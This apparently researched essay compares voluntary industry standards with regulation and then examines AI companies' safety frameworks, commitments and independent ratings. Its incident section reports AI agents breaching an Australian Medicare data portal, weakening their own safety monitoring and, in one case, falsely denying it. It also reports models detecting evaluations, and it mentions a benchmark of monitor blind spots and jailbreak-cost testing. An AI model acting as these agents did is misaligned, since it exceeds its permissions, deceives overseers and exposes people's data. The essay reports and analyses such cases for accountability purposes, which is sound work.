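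The officials' and activists' answers are the most striking, because one might expect people who work on environmental policy to notice when a company is offering less than a law would require. They may have noticed and still decided that a modest improvement was enough, or that their effort was better spent elsewhere, but the firms would get what they wanted either way.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This gives firms a reason to bring competitors into a programme, whereas a firm seeking a moat would keep them out. That incentive may help explain why the chemical makers' association required all its members to join Responsible Care and then expelled nobody for a decade.

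Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that voluntary action by companies can increase support for legislation rather than reduce it. Their two studies examined how support changed after companies announced the kinds of changes campaigners had demanded, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. The effect depended on people's political views.

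The two results may be compatible, because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went well beyond what companies were doing voluntarily, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require every company to do what some already did. After a large restaurant chain switches to cage-free eggs, people may conclude that others can afford to switch too, but may also lose interest in a law that would go further.

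If so, a company can influence which law it gets by choosing how much to improve voluntarily. A small improvement might hold off a strict rule, while an expensive one might build support for requiring competitors to do the same. This does not show that companies succeed at either. Supporting a law in a survey is much easier than campaigning for it, and in a real campaign opponents would point out that the voluntary programme was weak.

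### What certification costs a small forest owner

Forestry is a better place to look for a rise in rivals' costs, because an audit costs small owners much more per hectare than it costs large owners. A certifier has to travel to the forest, read the management plan and write a report whether the forest covers 40 hectares or 40,000. Suppose this costs $4,000 a year. An owner with 40 hectares pays $100 per hectare, while an owner with 40,000 hectares pays 10 cents.

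Actual certification costs also differ widely. Cubbage, Moore and colleagues (2009) surveyed certified owners in North and South America for *Costs and Benefits of Forest Certification in the Americas*. Typical annual costs ranged from about $6 to $39 per hectare on properties of less than 4,000 hectares, depending on the scheme and region, but were below 50 cents per hectare on properties of more than 400,000 hectares. Small owners therefore paid far more than twice as much per hectare as large owners, which meets the condition for a profitable rule in the simplest two-firm model.

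This gap puts many owners at a disadvantage. Butterfield, Hansen and colleagues (2005), in *Forest Certification and Small Forest Enterprises*, report that 4.9 million families owned about 44% of the forest in the contiguous United States, and that more than 60% of landowners had less than 3.6 hectares. In Finland the average holding was 34.5 hectares. Small American forests supplied nearly 60% of the wood fibre that the country's industry used.

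Many small owners also sell timber only occasionally. Over half of American owners had not harvested anything in the previous five years. A company that cuts trees every week can pay for an annual audit out of that year's sales, but a family that sells timber once in 20 years would have to pay for 20 years of certification from one harvest. If the family owns the forest mainly for recreation or because it surrounds their house, meeting an auditor's requirements could be more trouble than the timber is worth.

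The usual remedy is group certification, in which many owners share one certificate. A group manager makes sure members follow the rules, and the auditor visits only some of the forests each year. If 100 owners with 40 hectares each shared a $4,000 audit, the cost would fall from $100 to $1 per hectare. The manager's pay and the visits to several forests would add to that cost, but the saving could still be large.

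It helps if the owners already work together. PEFC adapted its scheme to forest owners' cooperatives, which are common in parts of Europe. The American industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) worked with Tree Farm, a programme for small landowners. The FSC offered group certificates and simpler procedures for small forests and those with little logging, but in 2005 Butterfield and colleagues found that neither measure had yet cut costs significantly in developing countries.

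A forest owner who finds certification too expensive can go without it as long as sawmills and paper companies still buy uncertified logs. When those buyers start to require certified wood, the owner must pay for a certificate, find another buyer or stop selling. The buyers have some power to insist, since the 50 largest forest companies processed 40% of the world's wood at the time of the 2005 study.

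This is good evidence that certification costs small owners more, but not that large owners planned it that way. Environmental groups founded the FSC, and Chile's two largest timber companies at first preferred a rival standard. The cost gap comes from the ordinary economics of an audit and would exist even if every large owner had opposed the scheme.

The cost figures also don't show how much business small owners have lost. Measuring that would require comparing the prices and sales of small uncertified owners before and after a nearby mill began to demand certificates. A mill might pay for audits to keep its suppliers, in which case small owners would not be at much of a disadvantage.

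### What buyers will pay for a label

Certified owners gain an advantage only if buyers pay more for their wood or buy more of it. In surveys, shoppers often say they would pay extra for products that protect the environment. Anderson and Hansen tested whether shoppers actually do this at two Home Depot stores in Oregon in the autumn of 2002. They put almost identical sheets of plywood in separate bins, one with an FSC label and one without, and counted how many customers bought from each.

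FSC-US's *Ecolabel Study* (2003) reports that the labelled plywood outsold the unlabelled plywood by two to one when their prices were equal. When the labelled plywood cost 2% more, the unlabelled plywood outsold it by 1.7 to one. The 2% difference therefore cut the labelled plywood's share of sales from about 67% to 37%. FSC-US, which promotes the label, said the results showed that the label gave certificate holders "a competitive advantage in the marketplace".

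A seller that doubles its sales at the same price is better off only if the extra profit exceeds the cost of certification. At equal prices, 100 customers would have bought about 67 labelled sheets. When the labelled sheets were priced 2% higher, they bought 37, a drop of nearly half. A producer could not recover much of an audit fee by charging these customers more, and would have to rely on selling a larger volume.

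The experiment covered one product in two shops. Anderson and Hansen (2004), in *Determining Consumer Preferences for Ecolabeled Forest Products*, warn against applying the results to the general population. Builders buy plywood mainly on price, while dining table buyers may care more about where the wood came from. Anderson and Hansen also suggest that customers might behave differently if they better understood what the label meant.

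Retailers seem to have cared even less about certification than their customers did. In 2005 and 2006 researchers at Louisiana State University asked the 500 largest American building-supply retailers how they chose forest products. Environmental certification came last of 21 criteria, according to BuildingGreen's *Forest Certification Ranks Last in Product Selection Criteria for Retailers*. Only 26% of the companies replied, but those that ignored a survey about certification were probably not the ones most interested in it.

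The chemical studies found something similar. Innes and Sam found no sign that firms selling directly to consumers were more likely to join 33/50, though they probably would have been if firms had joined to attract green customers. Firms in industries that faced consumer boycotts did seem more likely to join, but only in one version of the analysis. Avoiding a boycott may be worth more to a company than any extra price its customers will pay.

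Even a large premium would not by itself make certification a moat, because competitors can apply for the same label, and the premium should fall as more of them get it. Certification costs a large timber company a few cents per hectare. The advantage would last longest against small owners, for whom certification is expensive, but they would also gain the least from a 2% premium.

### The complaint that the FSC has a monopoly

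Some in the American timber industry say that the FSC has gained a monopoly. Their main complaint was that LEED, the leading American rating system for green buildings, for years gave credit for certified wood only if it had the FSC label. Wood certified by SFI, which the industry's trade association had set up in the 1990s, earned no credit, although many timber companies had already paid for SFI certificates.

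These companies had an interest in the outcome, so their estimates of the harm need independent support, but they could be right. If architects will buy only one kind of certified wood, a seller with another certificate must pay for a second audit or lose those customers. The organisation behind LEED began accepting wood from other schemes on a trial basis in 2016.

"Monopoly" overstates the FSC's position in the timber market as a whole. PEFC, which endorses SFI, covers more forest than the FSC. The plywood customers and the retailers also cared too little about certification for all of them to insist on FSC wood.

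The FSC also doesn't sell timber, and a company that meets its standard can get its certificate. But the standard may still be stricter than it needs to be, and buildings might be just as green with wood from another scheme. In Sweden, neither the FSC nor PEFC improved the outcomes that researchers measured. If both labels achieve the same thing, a rule that favours one is hard to justify, even when the cost to competitors is modest.

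### Binding rules have put small firms at a disadvantage

The evidence that some competitors' costs rose is stronger for binding rules than for voluntary standards, as one would expect, since a firm can decline a voluntary standard that costs too much.

*The Effect of Environmental Regulation on Optimal Plant Size and Factor Shares* (Pashigian, 1984) compared American industries that faced heavy pollution rules with others that did not. The rules reduced the number of plants in the affected industries and increased their average size. Small plants fared worse than large ones, as one would expect if much of the cost of compliance was fixed.

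*Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1987) separates the direct cost of workplace and pollution rules from an indirect effect, the advantage a firm gains when a rule costs its competitors more. The rules fell more heavily on smaller firms and on firms in the Sun Belt, the fast-growing southern and western states, which benefited larger firms and those in the older industrial north. Northern politicians and unions had an interest in such rules, but despite the paper's accusing title, the pattern of gains and losses does not prove that the winners arranged it.

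Cement shows how this can happen through the cost of entry. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act raised the sunk cost of opening a cement plant, which is money the owner cannot recover if the plant later closes. Existing firms had already built their plants and faced fewer new competitors. Ryan put the combined loss to producers and customers at $810 million or more, before counting any benefit from cleaner air, and most of that loss would be missed by looking only at the costs of existing plants.

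The cement study's dollar figures depend on the accuracy of its model of how firms decide to enter and leave the market. But the study comes closer to showing a moat than any of the studies of voluntary programmes, because it identifies a cost of entering the market that existing firms don't have to pay.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies may collect and share personal data, had a similar effect in a digital industry, at least at first. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect in May 2018, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and a standard index of market concentration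 rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

Most of the change had reversed by the end of 2018, when the overall number of suppliers and the concentration index were back to about where they started. The effect did persist in advertising, however, which regulators were watching most closely. An advantage that lasts a few months is hardly a moat, so the first week's figures alone would be misleading.

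Small app developers may have suffered more lasting harm. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been badly made or careless with users' data, and removing such apps was partly the law's purpose. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because some of the apps that were never released would probably have become popular.

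Large American technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR before it passed, so the advantage it gave Google and Facebook is not good evidence that they wanted the law in order to harm smaller companies. They may have misjudged their own interests, or they may have expected to lose more from the restrictions on data than they would gain from having fewer competitors.

### Companies that wanted the rule

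DuPont comes closer to the company in Denicolò's model, which improves first and then welcomes a law. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. DuPont resisted regulation for years but supported an international limit in 1986. In March 1988, six months after governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, it promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

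*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont had a commercial reason to change its mind about CFC regulation. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many companies could make. The substitutes were harder to develop, so a company with a strong research department could expect fewer competitors and higher prices, but only if a law forced customers to stop buying CFCs.

The timing equally supports the explanation that DuPont was responding to the science. It announced the phase-out days after a major scientific review confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning, and it had said in the 1970s that it would stop making CFCs if the science showed they were harmful. Its managers could have believed the scientists and also noticed that the company stood to gain. Any lead over its strongest competitors was fairly small, because the British company ICI began producing a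 substitute at about the same time. The public benefited greatly from the end of CFCs, whatever DuPont's reasons.

The oil company ARCO began selling a cleaner petrol for older cars in southern California in 1989, before any rule required it. In 1991 the state's air regulator adopted standards that made cleaner petrol compulsory from 1996. This looks like the same strategy of going first and letting the government impose the cost on everyone else. But politicians were then considering moving drivers from petrol to methanol, and a cleaner petrol made that seem less necessary. ARCO may have been trying to prevent a methanol law as much as to encourage the petrol standards.

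The case of Unocal, another Californian oil company, provides better evidence of intent. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Unocal of telling the state regulator that its research on cleaner petrol was free for anyone to use, while seeking patents on fuels that the new standards would require. The cost to competitors was also unusually clear, because a jury had decided in 1997 that ARCO and five other refiners should pay Unocal 5.75 cents for every gallon that infringed its patent. Unocal agreed in 2005 to stop enforcing the patents, which ended the case before the commission made a final ruling on whether the company had deceived anyone.

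## AI companies' safety promises compared with their conduct

In the Unocal case, regulators could compare what the company had told them with the patents it later sought. A similar comparison is possible for AI companies because they have made written safety promises since 2023, and several have since had to decide whether to keep them.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments range from red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) to supporting research on climate change. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the White House created no way to check whether they did.

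At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises. Nine had signed the first set, and the newcomers included Mistral, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. All 16 agreed to develop safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had reduced it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework two years later.

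Some of these promises have since become law. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The two state laws require large developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and the code calls for measurable thresholds with a safety margin. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

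The state laws also cover smaller disasters than some of the voluntary policies do. They count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's own framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An accident that killed 500 people could be a catastrophe under California law and still fall short of OpenAI's definition. But the state laws let each developer choose its own thresholds, and Congress has not passed any of the federal bills that would go further.

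According to the Future of Life Institute, companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the companies' voluntary promises. Similarly, some members of the 33/50 programme got credit for phasing out chemicals that a treaty would soon have banned.

### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

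*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025, is the most thorough check on the first set of promises. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights (a model's trained parameters) only to staff who need it. A company scored one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after December 2024.

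Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded promises, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

The average company met about 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

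| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

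The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full credit despite having nothing to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

The paper lists the software company Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another, so the bottom score has two possible values. The discrepancy changes the overall average by less than a point. Either way, at least ten companies published no evidence that they protected their models' weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so protecting them is one of the commitments most relevant to catastrophic risk.

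Companies did best at keeping their commitments where disclosure also helped them sell. All 16 described their models' capabilities, and the researchers attribute this disclosure to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every type of risk named in the commitments.

### Why the scores don't show that signing worked

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

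These are nearly the same finding, because all six Forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, signed early without joining the Forum and scored 37%, below the average for the September group. One company is weak evidence, but its score does not support the idea that signing early made a difference by itself. The scoring also favoured Forum members slightly, because companies could earn a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most that earned it did so through the Forum. That accounts for about three percentage points of the 34-point gap.

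Self-selection could easily explain the rest of the gap. The Forum's members include the developers of the most advanced models, and they had safety researchers, lawyers and bug bounty programmes before anyone asked them to sign. Some of the others hardly develop models. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Economists studying Responsible Care could compare members with chemical companies that did not join. Here every AI company had signed, and nobody had scored them before they signed. A better test would apply the same 30 indicators to documents from early 2023 and to similar companies that never signed. If, for example, the signatories had improved from 40% to 53% while the others improved from 30% to 43%, signing would probably have had no effect.

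The scores also measure what companies publish, which may differ considerably from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret gets zero, even though secrecy might be safer. Companies get a point for publishing an account of their red-teaming, regardless of what it found or whether anyone fixed it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

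Anthropic (2025) reports on its own voluntary commitments by matching its activities to the promises they are meant to fulfil, a format the study's researchers recommend to other companies. This makes claims easier to check, but the company still chooses what to include, much as members of Responsible Care once assessed themselves. Anthropic also reports that it is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Like ISO 14001, the standard applies to a company's management system, and the factory studies found only small or mixed benefits from that kind of certification.

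### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The White House commitments were fairly easy to keep, but a company that promised to stop developing a model could lose its place in the market by doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This commitment implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

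Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help an expert team create a weapon worse than COVID-19, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of request. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the model's weights would make such an attack significantly more likely. Meeting that standard would probably require security that can resist government hackers.

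Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the withdrawal of the promise to a collective action problem, in which a company that paused alone might let less careful ones take the lead and would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before events had tested it.

Williams and Freund report a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Strict promises have this weakness when the company that makes them also does the measuring.

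The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it can match them. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to adopt a competitor's safeguard if it is better and Anthropic could implement it at similar or lower cost, but does not necessarily promise to delay a release for it.

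That last promise would help spread safety measures that are cheap to copy, but it would not apply to a competitor's safeguard that was expensive to copy and so worked as a moat.

Anthropic also agreed to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. Outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A third party checks each year whether the company followed its own procedures.

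Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively. A pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and it could have prompted governments to act. They doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report, while defending the release, would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without copying the reports.

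Williams and Freund became more positive after a closer look. Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place, and the old promise was never as firm as it seemed. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

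In the signalling model, the footnote would let a careless company easily keep a promise that looked strict. Many people had not noticed the footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct them. Some of them now trust Anthropic's other promises less, which the company might have avoided by making the condition prominent from the start.

### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI had made its policy conditional ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the revision of April 2025, it would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar. The Decoder adds that any relaxation must not increase the overall risk.

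This condition may be weaker than it sounds. If a competitor's unsafe model is already available, a company can argue that releasing a second one adds little danger, and each later company can make the same argument. By the tenth release, the public may face much more danger than before the first, even though every company judged its own contribution small.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as an improvement, with stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing risks. The company also began publishing reports on how well its safeguards work. However, a policy can describe safeguards in more detail and also make it easier to release a model without them.

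The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked similar questions of every company, including what happens at a threshold and who has authority to stop a release. The table gives the date of the framework version they reviewed for each of the five companies that have one. Anthropic has revised its policy twice since then.

| Company | Version reviewed | Pledge to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
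| Anthropic | April 2026 | Now depends on competitors | Chief executive and a designated safety officer, sometimes with the board |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Requirements can change with competitors' behaviour | Executives, who can overrule the safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Effectively void, according to reviewers | Unclear |
| Meta | April 2026 | Weakened | Board has no power over releases |
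| xAI | August 2025 | No procedure links thresholds to releases | No defined authority |

Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover the risks of manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and models used only inside the company. Meta described in more detail how a model might contribute to a disaster. The reviewers praised these additions but still gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-.

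xAI is a different case, because the reviewers did not list it among the companies that had weakened a pledge to pause. Its framework sets a figure for catastrophic misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), which is more precise than most. But nothing in it says what xAI must do when a model crosses a threshold. A company that never made a firm promise can't break one, so counting broken promises would make xAI look better than Anthropic.

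The timing also complicates the fear that others will copy Anthropic's retreat. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic added a broader escape clause, and ten months before Anthropic ended its pause pledge. The companies may have been copying one another, or they may have responded separately to the same competition.

By mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause too. Each made this conditional on other leading companies, including those in the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Such an agreement would address the collective action problem directly. But no company has offered to go first or defined what would trigger the pause, so for now the endorsements don't require them to change anything they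 do.

### When companies accepted a cost

AI companies have sometimes kept a restriction even when it was expensive. Anthropic, for example, lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is better evidence of commitment than any published framework, because a company interested only in appearances would probably have compromised.

Journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike on a school that reportedly killed around 120 children. Press reports had linked the company's technology to the strike. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use would not have violated Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision. A company can therefore keep to its own limits without knowing what its product did, so its compliance is limited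 evidence about harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses altogether, but dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic also withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Yet Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy two months earlier. Anthropic's conduct on hacking was therefore more cautious than its written policy required. Lenox's distinction between joining a programme and showing restraint applies here, because a reader of the policy alone would not have predicted the decision.

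### What the incident reports add

Incidents are one check on a company's safety promises, and publishing a better policy is not enough to pass it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites.

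The most serious publicly known case occurred in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

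In the White House study, OpenAI had received full marks for sharing information. It earned the point for sharing with government through an agreement that gave an American safety institute access to its models. The score was not wrong, since the commitment did not oblige OpenAI to contact the Australian government. But it would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that OpenAI would promptly warn a government affected by one of its agents.

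A few days after the count of 19, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's suggestion that this might be "benign" over-persistence, though OpenAI had no explanation it found satisfactory.

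These disclosures are hard to compare with other companies' records. A company that looks for incidents and publishes them will seem more dangerous than one that does neither, just as chemical companies that reported their emissions more carefully may have seemed dirtier. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without the number of tasks the agents performed. If they completed ten million tasks, 19 incidents would be about two per million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others went unnoticed.

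A common reporting system would help, because the public now depends largely on companies to disclose evidence against themselves. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US government's Super Intelligence Force assigned one of its officials, Emil Michael, to establish ways to report incidents.

Some alleged harms also fall outside the frameworks. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then killed themselves. The frameworks deal with disasters that kill many people at once, so a company could follow its framework and still face these lawsuits.

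### What the independent ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's index has the broadest scope. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five companies all scored below 0.9. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

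Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades, so the results are informed opinions. The institute is a campaign group, and it chose both the questions and the panel. It acknowledges that it had to assume the companies' official reports were true.

One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer even though the products differ only marginally on the largest risks. This should matter to anyone who uses the grades to choose a supplier, because Anthropic's large lead over Mistral may reflect differences in research, transparency and governance more than in the chance of a catastrophe.

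Other ratings are based on tests of the models themselves, and these can differ from the ratings of companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can evidently be good at studying dangers and still release a model with weak protection against them.

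Two ratings from December 2026 cover other kinds of behaviour. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including under common methods of attack, while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The other rating tracks how models behave as agents, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between them, with open-weight models doing worst.

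These tests come closer to measuring risk, but a model's refusal to explain nerve agents is poor evidence of how it will behave with access to a company's servers. The results also go out of date quickly, since developers replace their models every few months. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a more basic problem, that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it. If so, even the results of an honest company that publishes everything might not show how its model behaves in ordinary use.

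### Whether the weaker promises raised the risk

It is fairly clear that the companies kept publishing policies and test results, which costs little, while four of them withdrew or weakened the promise to stop even if competitors continued. Keeping that promise could have ruined them. The effect on the public depends on facts that are much harder to find out.

Suppose there was a 10% chance that a company would have kept its pledge to pause, and that pausing would have avoided a 1% chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that half of this benefit would have been lost because customers moved to a less careful competitor. Dropping the pledge then raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. If the company would certainly have paused and no competitor could have taken its place, dropping the pledge raises the risk by one percentage point, 20 times as much.

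Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, which suggests that the first number is low. If Anthropic's argument about careless competitors is correct, a pause would have lost much of its benefit and might even have made matters worse. But that argument also suits a company that wants to continue, and no leading developer has yet tested it by pausing alone.

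## What safety research earns the companies that do it

A company that keeps a promise to pause will probably lose business. Some safety research can win business by making a product that more people want to buy. Other research mainly protects people who never use the product, and customers may ignore it or find it a nuisance.

| Research | Who benefits | How customers see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Mostly customers | The product works better |
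| Keeping agents from deceiving or sabotaging people | Customers and outsiders | They notice when it fails |
| Monitoring for misuse | Outsiders, and customers whose passwords thieves have stolen | Some object to the loss of privacy |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Mostly outsiders | Few notice |

### How human feedback became a product

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Given a request for five party ideas, an early model might have continued with five more requests. OpenAI's Alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend, tackled this by training them on human judgements. Researchers had first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to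 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

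The team called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the full GPT-3. A smaller model costs much less to run, so a company would have wanted this result even if it had no interest in safety.

Other results were more mixed. In tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%). InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased. The training also made the model worse on some standard tests, such as French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original training.

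In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. OpenAI and its competitors were soon routinely using human feedback to build chatbots. OpenAI had published the method eight months before ChatGPT's release, and it was fairly cheap to copy. The team had hired 40 contractors and trained its reward model on about 33,000 requests. Other researchers then simplified the method. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, describes three variants that don't use a separate reward model, one of which requires only a label of good or bad for each answer.

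OpenAI had user data that competitors couldn't copy from the paper. Most of the requests in that data came from people using earlier versions of the model, so a company with more users could collect more realistic data. But a company gets that advantage from having customers, whether or not it has a safety team.

It is hard to say whether human feedback reduced external harm. A model that follows instructions well will also follow harmful ones unless its developer trains it to refuse. ChatGPT's success also gave other companies a strong reason to build more capable models quickly.

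### Safeguards that customers ignore or dislike

Most customers would never know if a company stopped testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Most would also be unaware of SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that exploit blind spots in the systems that monitor AI models. Any company that runs such a system, including Anthropic's competitors, could use the benchmark.

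The blog also describes a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, to separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. A developer might sell the complete model to approved virology laboratories and a version without the dual-use modules to everyone else. The technique would then bring in customers the company might otherwise have to turn away, although competitors can read about it too.

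Some safeguards drive customers away. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals by AI models are pushing cybersecurity companies to use several models and to run open-weight ones themselves. These companies study attacks, so a filter that stops criminals can also block their work. If they switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't monitor how they use it.

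Anthropic kept records of how customers used Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the Claude Mythos Preview it had withheld in April. Such records make misuse easier to detect, but banks and hospitals may prefer "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Fable's data retention among the likely reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. He also blames unpopular models and stronger competition, so it is unclear how much the safeguard contributed.

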